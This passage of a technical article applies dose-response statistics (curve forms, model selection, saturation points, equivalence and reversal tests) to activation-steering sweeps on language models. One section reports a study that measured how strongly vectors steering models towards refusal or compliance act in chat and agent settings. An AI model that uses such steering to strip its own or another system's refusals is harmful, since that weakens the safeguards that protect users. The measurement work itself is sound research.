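If all target tokens had one score and all other tokens had another, the bracket would be constant and F would follow the formula of Bigelow and colleagues exactly. When scores vary, the log-odds rise unevenly, by 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 per unit of strength in the table. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore prove that F is a tanh curve of a *rescaled* strength. This result is weaker than it sounds, because any smooth curve that rises between 0 and 1 can be written as a tanh curve of some rescaled strength. The stronger conclusion is that F never falls. Plotting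 log-odds against strength would show whether they rise evenly in a particular model.

This result also means that a researcher who measures the response by the probability of one word may find that the curve reverses even though the model is expressing the concept more and more.

### The cost of steering and the limit at high strength

The same model also yields a formula for the quadratic damage to next-token prediction at small strengths:

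increase in loss ≈ ½ × (average variance of M) × α²

Loss is the standard measure of prediction error. The variance is taken over the tokens the unsteered model might produce in a given context. A vector does more damage per unit when the scores of likely tokens differ widely.

For very large strengths, a different argument applies to real transformers. Before a transformer turns its final activations into token scores, it rescales them to a standard size. As α grows, αv outweighs everything that came from the prompt, and after rescaling only the direction of v remains. The next-token probabilities then depend on the steering vector but not on the prompt, and the loss levels off.

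Every response calculated from those probabilities must eventually level off too, but the theory doesn't determine the level. The level could be high if the vector points to words the judge accepts, or low if it points to punctuation. For balanced yes-or-no questions it would be 0.5, which may explain the drift Bigelow and colleagues saw.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts including joy, evil, lying and sycophancy. They consistently found the predicted pattern for individual tokens, in which most tokens' probabilities rose and then fell while a few tokens came to dominate. The loss also levelled off as predicted at large strengths in either direction.

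The S-shape was less reliable for whole concepts. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and scored them with their yes-or-no judge. They describe the curves as "mostly sigmoidal" and the prediction as "partially verified". The curves departed from the S-shape more often when early layers were steered, and they were less clean for harder concepts such as lying than for joy. In some cases, the most likely token at high strength was a dash or a full stop, and the text degenerated.

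In one departure, steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came largely from the judge wrongly counting answers with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt with examples of near misses removed most of that rise.

Under the original judge prompt, any word linked to the concept counted, even in a sentence that made no sense. High values on these curves therefore show only that such words were present, and the answers may not have been usable. If the judge had also required coherent text, the curve could have fallen.

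Both theories support a logistic-like curve for the presence of a concept at moderate strengths. They do not predict the shape of the curve for a judge's 0-to-100 ratings, and their formulas for the concept's probability do not allow the reversals that researchers have observed at high strengths. When a sweep extends into incoherent text, the candidate curves therefore need to include one that rises and then falls.

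### Choosing a form from the data

A plot of the residuals (observed minus fitted responses) against dose shows where a form fails. The invented sycophancy sweep from the first section follows a Hill curve up to strength 8. That curve predicts ratings of 89.0 at strength 9 and 89.4 at strength 10, but the observed ratings are 79 and 52. The residuals of about −10 and −37 show that the ratings fall while the fitted curve keeps rising.

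The Hill curve's poor fit at high strengths would be harder to see if the researcher had fitted it to all eleven strengths. The low final ratings would lower the estimated ceiling, so the curve would run below the ratings at strengths 6 to 8 and above the rating at 10. A run of positive residuals followed by a large negative one at the highest strength is a sign that the curve can't follow a decline in the ratings.

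Residuals shrink whenever a formula gains parameters, so comparing forms by fit alone favours the most flexible one. *Information criteria* add a penalty. The two most common are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L  and  BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

where k is the number of fitted parameters, N is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the form. Lower values are better.

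Schorning, Bornkamp and colleagues (2015), in *Model Selection versus Model Averaging in Dose Finding Studies*, show that AIC and BIC may do little to help choose between forms. They fitted five forms to data from a placebo and four doses of a lung drug, then converted each criterion into weights that add up to 100 per cent. A form's weight is proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between its AIC or BIC and the lowest value among the five.

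| Form | Weight by AIC | Weight by BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 15% | 58% |
| Quadratic | 30% | 19% |
| Emax | 36% | 22% |
| Sigmoid Emax | 13% | 1% |
| Separate mean for each dose | 6% | 0% |

The Emax curve, which can level off but not turn down, and the quadratic, which can turn down, score similarly on AIC. The line, which can do neither, scores best on BIC. In simulated trials where the true form was known, selecting by AIC identified it 43 per cent of the time on average, and selecting by BIC 34 per cent. BIC did very well when the true form was a line and often badly otherwise, because its larger penalty for each parameter favours simpler forms.

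BIC has a further problem in steering experiments, where it is easy to generate more answers. Schorning and colleagues found that the model BIC selected changed with the number of observations even when the precision of the estimated curve stayed the same, while AIC was nearly unaffected except in very small samples. BIC's penalty per parameter is 2.2 if a researcher enters nine dose means, but rises to 6.8 if they enter the 900 answers behind those means. Both criteria also assume a correct likelihood, which has to account for any dependence between answers to the same question.

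Testing each form on left-out data avoids the need for a penalty, provided the researcher leaves out whole doses. If the researcher leaves out a random tenth of the answers, each form is still fitted to answers from every dose. Leaving out one middle dose tests interpolation, and the five curves in the earlier example interpolate equally well. To test a form at the highest doses, the researcher should fit it without them and compare its predictions with the responses there.

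The highest dose also has to be high enough to distinguish the candidate curves. In that example, a measurement at dose 12 would rule out the line but not separate the logistic from the quadratic, which predict 88.6 and 87.2. At dose 16 their predictions are further apart, at 89.8 and 76.4.

### Testing and fitting several shapes with MCP-Mod

Drug developers face the same uncertainty about the curve's form and have a standard procedure for handling it, MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modelling). *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (Pinheiro, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2013) sets out a general version. This version needs only the estimated response at each dose and the covariances between those estimates, which a steering sweep can supply. It can therefore handle yes-or-no verdicts and the same questions being reused at every dose.

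Before collecting data, the researcher lists several candidate shapes and guesses their parameters, such as an Emax curve with a half-maximal dose of 2. Each shape has a *contrast*, the set of weights adding up to zero that best detects it. If the mean responses at each dose are independent and equally precise, the weights are the shape's values minus their average. For a line over five evenly spaced doses, the weights are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For a shape with values 0, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, they are −0.75, 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25.

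The testing step multiplies the dose means by each set of weights, adds the products and divides the sum by its standard error. The largest result is the test statistic. Its threshold accounts for the number of shapes and how much they overlap, which keeps the overall rate of false positives at the chosen level. The guessed parameters must stay fixed during this step, because adjusting them to the data would produce too many false positives.

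If at least one shape passes, the researcher refits the passing forms, this time estimating all their parameters. The final curve is either the form that scores best on a criterion such as AIC or an average of the forms, weighted as in the lung-drug example.

The test shows that dose affects the response, but a shape can pass it without being correct. Suppose five doses have mean ratings of 10, 40, 50, 50 and 50, each with a standard error of 3. The plateau contrast gives a statistic of 11.5. The straight-line contrast gives 9.5, which is also far above any usual threshold, even though the ratings level off at the third dose. The fits in the second step have to determine the shape.

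The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014) endorsed the procedure for mid-stage drug trials. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration also recognises it. The European opinion requires at least four doses, including zero, for the fitting step. It reports the developers' rule of thumb of four to seven active doses across a more than tenfold range, with three to seven candidate shapes. It also warns that a sample sized to detect an effect is usually too small to estimate the curve.

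According to the same opinion, a "dose" can be any ordered quantity as long as the differences between its values are interpretable. Steering strength and the number of examples meet this condition, but intensity words don't unless the spacing between them has been measured.

*Point and interval estimation of the target dose using weighted regression modelling* (2020) criticises relying on guessed parameters, which can reduce the power of the test and make the selection unreliable. It adds that the true curve may not be among the candidates. In a steering sweep, this would happen if all the candidate curves only rise but high strengths reduce the behaviour. Including a candidate model with a separate mean for each dose partly guards against this, although in simulations by Schorning and colleagues it made some estimates worse, partly because AIC penalised its many parameters too lightly.

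Averaging across forms usually works better than picking one. In those simulations, averaging gave somewhat more accurate estimates, and selecting one form by BIC required about 17 per cent more observations to match its precision. Selection also tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow, because they don't include the uncertainty about whether the chosen form is right.

Averaging the fitted curves can't make up for missing doses. With equal weights, the five curves fitted to doses 2 to 6 average 103 at dose 16, a value none of them predicts. The range of their predictions, from 76 to 162, is more useful because it shows that the researcher should test higher doses before choosing a form.

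## Locating the saturation point

Researchers use "saturation" for at least four quantities, so the saturation point depends on the definition even when one formula fits the whole sweep. The table applies each definition to curve B from earlier, 10 + 80d²/(d² + 4), at doses 1 to 9.

| Quantity | Definition | Value on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The response that the curve approaches as dose grows | A rating of 90, which no dose reaches |
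| ED90 | The dose that produces 90 per cent of the rise from baseline to ceiling | Dose 6 |
| Break | The dose at which the best-fitting broken line turns flat | Dose 4.4 |
| Start of the plateau | The lowest tested dose whose response is within a stated margin of the best | Dose 6 with a margin of five points, dose 8 with a margin of two |

The ceiling is a level of response, whereas each of the other three definitions gives a dose at which the curve is close enough to flat.

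ED90 and the five-point margin both give dose 6 here, but this is a coincidence, since ED90 is based on a share of the curve's total rise and the margin on a fixed number of points. If curve B rose by 10 points instead of 80, with the same half-maximal dose and steepness, ED90 would still be 6, but the lowest tested dose within five points of the best would be 2. ED90 is useful for comparing curves on different scales, while the margin helps a developer judge whether a stronger dose would make enough difference to matter.

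### From the half-maximal dose to ED90

On a Hill curve, ED90 follows from the half-maximal dose and the exponent h. Han, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian model-free dose-finding approach in Phase II clinical trials*, give the inverse of the Hill formula, which converts a response y back into a dose:

d = ED50 × (Emax / (Emax + E₀ − y) − 1)^(1/h)

At 90 per cent of the rise, y = E₀ + 0.9 × Emax. The denominator is then 0.1 × Emax, the fraction is 10, and the bracket is 9. Therefore

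ED90 = ED50 × 9^(1/h)

On a Hill curve, ED90, the dose that produces 90% of the rise, is the half-maximal dose times 9^(1/h). Curve B has a half-maximal dose of 2 and h = 2, so its ED90 is 2 × 3 = 6. The multiplier would be 9 with h = 1 and about 1.7 with h = 4. For any other share p of the rise, p/(1 − p) replaces the 9 in the formula, so ED95 uses 19. On a logistic curve of width w, ED90 is ED50 + 2.2w, with the rise measured from the curve's lower level.

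An error in h therefore has a large effect on ED90. If ED50 is exactly 2 but h could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, ED90 could be from 8.7 down to 4.8. Han and colleagues cite a review of drug studies in which h was most often near 2 and rarely below 1 or above 5. As h goes from 1 to 5, the ratio of ED90 to ED50 falls from 9 to about 1.6.

Dose-response studies don't always test doses high enough to locate the saturation point reliably. *Median effective dose of intravenous nalmefene for preventing sufentanil-induced cough in children* tested doses up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram and estimated ED50 at 0.064 (95 per cent interval 0.036 to 0.096). Its ED95 estimate, which it labelled exploratory, was 0.242 (0.114 to 1.948), more than twice the highest dose tested. *Monotonic Nonparametric Dose Response Model* (2019), whose method assumes only the direction of the curve, left ED90 blank for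 three of its four datasets because it lay outside the tested doses.

### Fitting the curve and its intervals

Nonlinear least squares finds the values of E₀, Emax, ED50 and h that minimise

Σ wᵢ × (ȳᵢ − f(dᵢ))²

where ȳᵢ is the mean response at dose dᵢ, f is the formula, and the weight wᵢ is usually one divided by the squared standard error of that mean. Software starts from a guess and improves it step by step. It can stop at a poor solution, so a researcher should try several starting points.

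Once ED50 and h are fixed, E₀ and Emax are the intercept and slope of an ordinary linear regression. The researcher can therefore try a grid of values for ED50 and h, run a regression at each pair, and keep the best fit.

The same trick produces a *profile-likelihood interval*. To build one for ED50, the researcher fixes ED50 at each of many values, refits the other parameters, and records the log-likelihood. The 95 per cent interval contains every value at which twice the log-likelihood is within 3.84 of its maximum. If the errors are normal and their size is known, this means the weighted sum of squares is within 3.84 of its minimum. For an ED90 interval, the researcher replaces ED50 in the formula with ED90/9^(1/h) and profiles ED90 instead.

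The usual alternative to a profile likelihood interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval is symmetric, but the uncertainty about a half-maximal dose is often asymmetric. Åstrand (2012), in *Log likelihood profile intervals for ED50*, simulated sweeps from an Emax curve and found that the lower limits of symmetric intervals were consistently too optimistic and the upper limits too cautious. Profile likelihood limits came closest to the stated coverage.

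A bootstrap interval requires less theory. The researcher resamples the questions with replacement, refits the curve, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the estimates. Some of the resampled datasets will show no sign of a ceiling, and the fit may fail on them. Leaving out those failures makes the ceiling look better established than it is. *Fitting Emax models to clinical trial dose–response data* (Brain, Kirby and Larionov, 2014) limited the parameters so that every fit gave an answer, and found that profile likelihood performed better than the bootstrap for trials with a poorly defined ceiling.

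When a curve's estimated ceiling exactly equals a limit set during fitting, the value came from the limit and not from the data. Lavelle, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI-Ready Data for Anti-Cancer Drug Response Modeling*, fitted logistic curves to several million drug experiments, and in the first round of fitting they confined the response at infinite dose to values between 0 and 1. Limits like these are sensible for processing data in bulk, but they can produce such estimates.

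### Why an early stop hides the ceiling

Two invented Emax curves show what happens when the highest dose tested is too low. Both have a baseline of zero and h = 1. The first has a ceiling of 40 and a half-maximal dose of 10, and the second has a ceiling of 80 and a half-maximal dose of 25.

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 40, ED50 10 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
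| Ceiling 80, ED50 25 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 13.3 | 35.6 | 53.3 |

The curves differ by less than 0.8 points from dose 1 to dose 5, although one ceiling is twice the other. A higher ceiling and a higher half-maximal dose almost cancel out, because the response at low doses is roughly d × Emax/ED50. The sweep therefore measures the ratio of the two parameters far better than either one alone.

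A straight line fits these doses nearly as well. If the five means lay exactly on the first curve and each had a standard error of 3 points, the best straight line would have a weighted sum of squares of 0.06, well below the profile threshold of 3.84. A line has no ceiling, so the interval for the ceiling has no upper limit. Statisticians call such a parameter *practically non-identifiable*. *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function* describes its sign, a profile that stays flat on one side, and notes that more data could fix the problem. In a steering sweep, data from higher doses help most.

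Aletti, Flournoy and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation under the Emax model*, proved that the difficulty comes from the model and the data, not the software. As ED50 grows without limit and Emax grows in proportion, Emax curves approach a straight line without ever becoming one. If a line fits the data better than every Emax curve, there is no best Emax curve, and the search pushes ED50 and Emax towards infinity. With normally distributed errors, there is some chance that no best fit exists whatever doses are used, though the chance shrinks as the data become more precise.

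Some software makes this failure easy to miss. The R package clinDR has a function titled *Fit 4- or 3-parameter Emax model substituting simpler curves*, which returns a linear, log-linear or exponential curve if its Emax fits don't converge. None of these curves has a ceiling, so a researcher looking for a saturation point should check which curve the function returned.

One option is to report the initial slope, Emax/ED50, which the sweep can measure. Schoemaker, van Gerven and Cohen (1998) recommend it in *Estimating potency for the Emax-model without attaining maximal effects*. In eight simulations of curves cut short to various degrees, its relative error was always lower than those of Emax and ED50. The slope is 4.0 for the first invented curve and 3.2 for the second, a difference of a quarter, while the ceilings differ by a factor of two. It doesn't work for an S-shaped Hill curve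 such as curve B, whose slope at dose zero is zero.

Groth proposes replacing ED50 with its reciprocal, a curvature parameter that equals zero when the response doesn't saturate. An interval for the curvature that includes zero makes it clear that the data don't rule out a response that never saturates, whereas an ED50 interval with no upper limit may look like a computing error.

### Estimating a break

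A broken line has an exact saturation point, d*, but a smooth response has no break, so the estimate depends on the range of doses. For curve B, the best-fitting broken line turns flat at dose 4.4 when fitted to doses 1 to 9, but at 3.6 when fitted only to doses 1 to 6. The curve is at about 76 at dose 4.4 and rises another ten points by dose 9. Replacing the rising line with a parabola that levels off smoothly moves the break to 6.0 and fits all nine doses much better.

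For curve B, the sum of squared errors has two low points, one at 3.8 and a lower one at 4.4. A search that starts near 3.5 can stop at 3.8 and miss the lower point. *Early African Swine Fever Dynamics in Wild Boar After Reemergence in Catalonia*, which looked for a change in the speed of an epidemic, dealt with this problem by starting the search from seven different places and keeping the best result.

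Testing whether a break exists is harder than locating one. If the true relationship is a straight line, the breakpoint d* has no true value, so the usual theory behind p-values does not apply. *Early African Swine Fever Dynamics in Wild Boar After Reemergence in Catalonia* used Davies' test, which tests for a change of slope when the location of the break is unknown. A significant result shows only that the slope changes, so to claim a plateau, the researcher must also show that the second slope is close to zero.

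When a plateau is plausible, the upper confidence limit of the breakpoint is more useful than the estimate itself. *Whole-body net protein balance plateaus in response to increasing protein intakes* estimated the intake needed to reach a plateau and calculated its upper confidence limit. For a steering vector, that limit would be a strength by which the response has probably flattened, provided a broken line describes the response fairly well.

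### Testing for a plateau

A test comparing the top two doses can miss a real rise if the sweep is too small, so a non-significant difference does not establish a plateau, although many researchers look for one this way. With 100 independent answers at each dose and a standard deviation of 30 points, the test misses a real rise of five points 78 per cent of the time. With fewer answers, it would miss the rise more often.

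An *equivalence test* presumes that the two doses differ meaningfully in effect unless the data show otherwise. Before the sweep, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in use. The doses count as equivalent only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference in their effects lies entirely within that margin, which means between −5 and 5 for a margin of five points.

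The procedure uses a 90 per cent interval because it combines two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. One tests against a rise of five points or more, and the other against a fall of five points or more. Each test rejects its hypothesis if the observed difference is at least 1.645 standard errors inside its limit, so both reject exactly when the 90 per cent interval fits between the limits.

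Curve B rises by 0.9 points in its last step. The table shows how the conclusion depends on precision when the measured rise is exactly 0.9 points.

| Answers at each dose | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict with a margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, independent | 9.5 | −17.7 to 19.5 | −14.7 to 16.5 | Undecided |
| 100, independent | 4.2 | −7.4 to 9.3 | −6.0 to 7.9 | Undecided |
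| 100, same questions at both doses | 2.1 | −3.2 to 5.1 | −2.5 to 4.4 | Equivalent |
| 10,000, independent | 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.8 | 0.2 to 1.6 | Equivalent, with a significant rise |

None of the first three differences is statistically significant, but only the third supports a plateau. The last difference is significant but also supports a plateau, because the rise is too small to matter.

To find where the plateau starts, a researcher can compare each dose with the top one, working downwards and stopping at the first dose that can't be shown to fall within the chosen margin. Fixing the order in advance keeps the overall risk of a false claim at 5 per cent without further correction. The lowest dose that passes is an upper limit on the saturation point, since a larger sweep might show that dose 6 is within the margin when a smaller one could show this only for dose 8.

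Comparing each dose with the best observed mean is riskier. If four doses share the same true response and each mean has a standard error of 3 points, the highest mean will be about 3 points too high on average. That error is more than half of a five-point margin. The highest dose is a better reference if the researcher chooses it beforehand and the response hasn't started to fall there.

Equivalence tests also work for whole curves. *Assessing the similarity of dose response and target doses* (Bretz, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2016) derives a confidence interval for the largest gap between two fitted curves over a range of doses, and a similar method for the gap between two target doses. Both were meant for comparing two groups of patients, but a steering researcher could use them to compare two vectors or two settings.

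### Potency and efficacy

Two response curves can differ in *potency*, meaning how little dose is needed, or in *efficacy*, meaning how high the response can go. A lower half-maximal dose means higher potency, and the ceiling measures efficacy. Doubling the length of a steering vector halves its half-maximal strength but leaves its ceiling unchanged, so it raises potency and not efficacy.

Maximum effect (efficacy) and half-maximal concentration (potency) can both change at once. *Exposure-driven tolerance modeling of efpeglenatide-induced nausea or vomiting using repeated time-to-event analysis* modelled how patients get used to a drug's side effects. At full tolerance, the maximum effect was 83 per cent lower and the half-maximal concentration had roughly doubled. Separating potency from efficacy takes good data, and the bootstrap intervals for the starting values of both parameters were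 fairly wide.

A comparison at one dose can't show whether a vector's ceiling has fallen or its half-maximal dose has risen. Suppose that in chat a vector's effect is 80d/(d + 4), which is 40 points at dose 4, but in a second setting the effect at that dose is only 20 points. The half-maximal dose could have risen from 4 to 12 with the ceiling still at 80, or the ceiling could have fallen to 40 with the half-maximal dose still at 4. At dose 36, the effect would be 60 points under the first explanation and 36 under the second. A stronger dose will restore the lost effect only if the first explanation is right.

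### Steering vectors carried from chat to agents

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (July 2026) tested this argument on vectors that control refusal. Researchers usually choose a steering strength in ordinary chat, but developers may then use the model as an agent. An earlier study had summarised the change in steering's effect as a *gain ratio*, the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat, measured at one dose.

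The new study varied the dose in both settings for six models. Each request was worded identically in both, but in the agent setting it came inside instructions for using dummy tools. For each model and direction (towards refusal or compliance), the study used 200 requests and always took the model's most probable next token. It required at least five doses, spanning at least a fourfold range and lying on both sides of the half-maximal dose. It then fitted a logistic curve to the coherent outputs in each setting and resampled the requests 10,000 times to get intervals.

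| Model | Steered towards | ED50 in chat | ED50 in agents | Difference (95% interval) | Agent dose ÷ chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) | 1.21 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Compliance | 17.88 | 12.38 | −5.50 (−7.85 to −3.18) | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Compliance | 17.05 | 6.19 | −10.86 (−15.81 to −4.61) | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal | 33.01 | 20.64 | −12.37 (−13.73 to −10.88) | 0.63 |
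| Gemma 3 12B | Refusal | 2,319.8 | 1,433.7 | −886.1 (−945.4 to −806.5) | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Refusal | 17.76 | 17.53 | −0.24 (−1.30 to 0.82) | 0.99 |
| Starling 7B (excluded) | Compliance | 7.31 | 6.94 | −0.37 (−1.21 to 0.49) | 0.95 |
| OLMo 2 7B (excluded) | Refusal | 16.70 | 37.11 | Not valid | Not valid |

The study excluded a combination if a half-maximal dose was so high that random vectors of the same length separated the two settings as much as the real vector did.

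For four combinations, the vector was more potent in agents than in chat, and for one it was less potent. When Qwen2.5 7B was steered towards compliance, the half-maximal dose in chat was 2.8 times the half-maximal dose in the agent setting.

The gain ratio did not show these differences. It was 1.00 for Llama at dose 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5 7B steered towards refusal at dose 53, with overlapping intervals, although Llama needed 21 per cent more dose in agents and Qwen needed 37 per cent less. Both readings come from high doses, where the two curves have levelled off at almost the same height, so the ratio is close to 1 regardless of the dose needed to reach that height. The study found nine such overlaps among 80 pairs of readings, all involving Llama, which is enough to show that the ratio can mislead but not that it often does.

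Two ways of calculating the ratio also led to opposite conclusions about the same Llama outputs, and both intervals excluded 1. The ratio was 0.97 when calculated from the areas under the curves, which suggests weaker steering in agents, but 1.11 at the top dose, which suggests stronger steering.

If only potency changed, the agent curve might be the chat curve shifted sideways. A sideways shift fitted better than a vertical stretch in all five combinations in this part of the analysis, or in four without the doses above the study's validity limit.

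The study tested whether one curve was simply the other shifted sideways by comparing the gap between them at 25 per cent of the response with the gap at 75 per cent. A sideways shift would make the two gaps equal, but the confidence interval excluded equal gaps in three of the five combinations.

This test uses ordinary dose units, so it would also reject curves that differ only by a constant multiple of the dose. Llama's curves don't fit that pattern, because a constant multiple would have made the gap grow at higher response levels, and the estimated gap shrank from 1.25 at the 10 per cent level to 0.78 at the 90 per cent level. The half-maximal dose therefore locates each curve only at the 50 per cent level, and the gap at other levels may be larger or smaller.

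The study measured potency much better than efficacy. The fitted upper levels in chat and agents agreed to within 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study did not conclude from this that the vectors could achieve equally much in both settings, because a vector that removes refusals will eventually bring them to zero, however many there were. It also uses "efficacy" to mean whether outputs at a given dose are still coherent.

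The evidence that the shift can go either way comes only from Llama. When the study refitted that combination without the doses above its validity limit, the estimated shift was 1.35, with an interval from −0.03 to 1.59, which just includes zero. The choice of curve changed the size of the shifts by up to a factor of three but didn't change their direction.

Some of the shift may come from the prompts, since the chat prompt included an instruction to comply and the agent prompt didn't. Differences in activation length, in the activations' starting alignment with the vector, and in how far each unit of dose moved them didn't explain the pattern. None of these doubts affects the case against the gain ratio, because a single number can't determine two unknowns.

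A fitted half-maximal dose can be badly wrong, as it was when OLMo 2 7B was steered towards refusal. In the agent setting, the response was 0.995 at dose 30 and about zero at dose 43, where only 1 per cent of outputs were still coherent. The logistic curve can't rise and then fall, so the software fitted a falling curve with its midpoint at 37.1, between those two doses. By that estimate, the half-maximal dose was 20.4 units higher in agents than in chat. When measured as the dose at which the observed response first passed the halfway mark, it was 3.6 units lower. The study accepted neither estimate, because the sweep had run past the point where the text collapsed.

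## Detecting a reversal at high intensity

OLMo 2 7B's response fell from 0.995 to about zero between two doses, which was obvious without a statistical test. Most falls at the highest doses in a sweep are smaller and can look much like a noisy plateau.

A reversal, or negative slope over some upper range of doses, means that the expected response is lower at a high dose than at some lower dose. On a plateau, the expected responses are practically equal, but the measured means still differ by chance. If the last four doses have the same expected response, the last mean will be below the highest of the four in three out of four sweeps.

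A confidence interval for the change from an earlier dose to the top dose can test for both a reversal and a plateau. If changes within five points count as a plateau, an interval from −12 to −6 supports a reversal large enough to matter, while one from −9 to 3 is compatible with either a plateau or a reversal.

The researcher should choose the earlier dose before seeing the results. If the means are independent and each has a standard error of 3 points, a drop from one preselected dose must exceed 7.0 points to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If the researcher instead picks the best of three earlier doses after seeing the results, the threshold rises to 8.7 points under Dunnett's test, which allows for that choice.

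### How a quadratic fit creates a false peak

Many researchers look for a reversal by fitting a quadratic and checking whether the squared term is negative and significant. This is unsafe. Curve B from earlier, 10 + 80d²/(d² + 4), rises at every dose, but the best-fitting quadratic for doses 1 to 9 is

79.8 + 6.53(d − 5) − 1.45(d − 5)²

which peaks at dose 7.3. From there the fitted curve falls by 4.4 points to dose 9, while curve B itself is still rising. The fit has an R² of 0.97, so a good overall fit is no protection.

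In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) explains how such peaks arise. A quadratic fitted to a steep rise that then flattens can't stay flat, so it turns down at higher doses. Its slope at high doses may therefore reflect data at low doses. Refitting curve B without doses 1 and 2 changes the quadratic's slope at dose 9 from −5.0 to −1.0 points per level, although the high-dose data are the same.

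Simonsohn's example is a published study of 188 employees who reported how much they used AI at work and whose supervisors rated their creativity. The study fitted a quadratic and concluded that creativity was highest at moderate use. But 38 per cent of the answers were between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale of AI use, and under 10 per cent were between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the lowest group, the downturn at high use disappeared.

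### Testing the slope at both ends

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test for economists, who often look for U-shaped and hump-shaped relationships. The researcher fits

response = α + βd + γf(d)

where f is a known function such as d² or 1/d. The slope at dose d is then β + γf′(d). For a hump, this slope must be positive at the lowest dose and negative at the highest. The null hypothesis is that at least one of these conditions fails, and the test rejects it only if separate one-sided tests are significant at both ends. The overall p-value is the larger of the two.

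The test is significant at the 5 per cent level exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the peak lies wholly inside the tested range. For a quadratic, the peak is at −β/(2γ). Because this is a ratio of two uncertain estimates, Lind and Mehlum use Fieller's method to calculate the interval.

Their example uses 232 observations of income and inequality from 29 countries. Many researchers would have tested only the two coefficients of the quadratic, which were both clearly significant, with t-values of 2.8 and 2.9. The slope at the highest income had a t-value of only 1.85, so the evidence for a hump was much weaker (p = 0.03).

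The test assumes that f is the right function and that the curve turns at most once. Lind and Mehlum warn that a quadratic gives a false peak when the true curve bends without turning, but their test has the same problem if f is a quadratic. If the nine means lay exactly on curve B, each with a standard error of 3 points, the quadratic would give a slope of −5.0 at dose 9, with a standard error of 1.4. The p-value would be 0.0002 for a fall that doesn't exist, and the 90 per cent interval for the peak would be 6.8 to 7.9. With f(d) = 1/d, the other common choice they discuss, the estimated slope at dose 9 would be +2.3.

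The quadratic version can also miss a reversal when only the last dose falls. For example, ratings might follow line A, 5 + 9d, up to dose 8, then fall to 50 at dose 9 instead of reaching 86 because the text breaks down. The drop from dose 8 is 27 points, or 6.4 standard errors. But the quadratic must also fit the steady rise, so its slope at dose 9 is only −2.1, again with a standard error of 1.4, and the p-value is 0.07.

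### Fitting two separate lines

The two-lines test (Simonsohn, 2017, *Two-lines*) fits one straight line to the lower doses and another to the higher doses, which avoids choosing a formula for the whole curve. A reversal requires a positive slope on the first line and a negative slope on the second, each individually significant. Neither line has to describe the curve well, because its slope estimates the average slope in its range even if the curve bends there. The lines must not be forced to meet, because that makes their slopes depend on each other and can produce many false positives.

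The difficult step is deciding where the upper line begins. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves the breakpoint to strengthen the weaker of the two lines at the expense of the stronger. In simulations, the procedure detected real reversals more often than the alternatives, and splitting at the quadratic's peak did worst. In the same simulations, quadratic tests, including the kind Lind and Mehlum proposed, could produce a false reversal every time for some curves that only rise, such as a logarithm.

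After publication, a reader found a case in which the two-lines test had a false-positive rate of about 20 per cent because one part of the data was noisier than the other. To remedy this, Simonsohn used robust standard errors, which don't assume equal noise everywhere.

A sweep with only a few doses limits the test, because the upper line needs at least two dose levels and may have to include some where the response is still rising. On line A with the collapse at dose 9, an upper line through doses 7 to 9 has a slope of −9.0 (standard error 2.1), which is clearly significant. If the upper line starts at dose 6, the slope is −1.8 (standard error 1.3), which is not significant, and if it starts at dose 5, the slope is positive. When the response falls only at the last dose, the result therefore depends almost entirely on where the breakpoint is placed.

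### Umbrella tests from toxicology

Toxicologists have long dealt with responses that rise and then fall as the dose increases, a shape statisticians call an *umbrella* pattern. The Mack–Wolfe test checks for this pattern by comparing pairs of outputs at different doses. Up to a proposed peak, it counts the pairs in which the higher-dose output scores higher, as the Jonckheere–Terpstra test does. From the peak onwards, it counts the pairs in which the higher-dose output scores lower. The test statistic is the sum of the two counts.

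If the peak is unknown, the researcher estimates it as the dose whose outputs most often score higher than outputs at the other doses. Chen and Wolfe (1993) note in *Nonparametric Procedures for Comparing Umbrella Pattern Treatment Effects with a Control* that this is the dose with the highest average rank when every dose has the same number of observations. The p-value must account for estimating the peak from the same data, which software does by shuffling the data many times.

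The software page *mackWolfeTest function* includes a small dataset on bacteria exposed to a dye. Three plates at each of six doses gave average counts of 27, 58, 75, 67, 33 and 23 mutant colonies. With the peak placed at the third dose, the test compares 81 pairs of plates, and 72 of them fit a rise up to that dose and a fall after it. Chance would give about 40, and the p-value is below 0.001.

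The test makes no assumption about the curve's formula, but it assumes that the distributions at different doses have the same shape and differ only in location. Judge ratings may violate this assumption if strong steering also makes them more variable. A greater weakness is that a significant result doesn't establish a reversal. According to RDocumentation, the null hypothesis is that all doses have the same effect, and the alternative requires only one strict rise or fall somewhere in an umbrella order, so a response that rises and then stays flat satisfies it. If the response falls only at the last of nine doses, 28 of the 29 dose comparisons come from the rising side.

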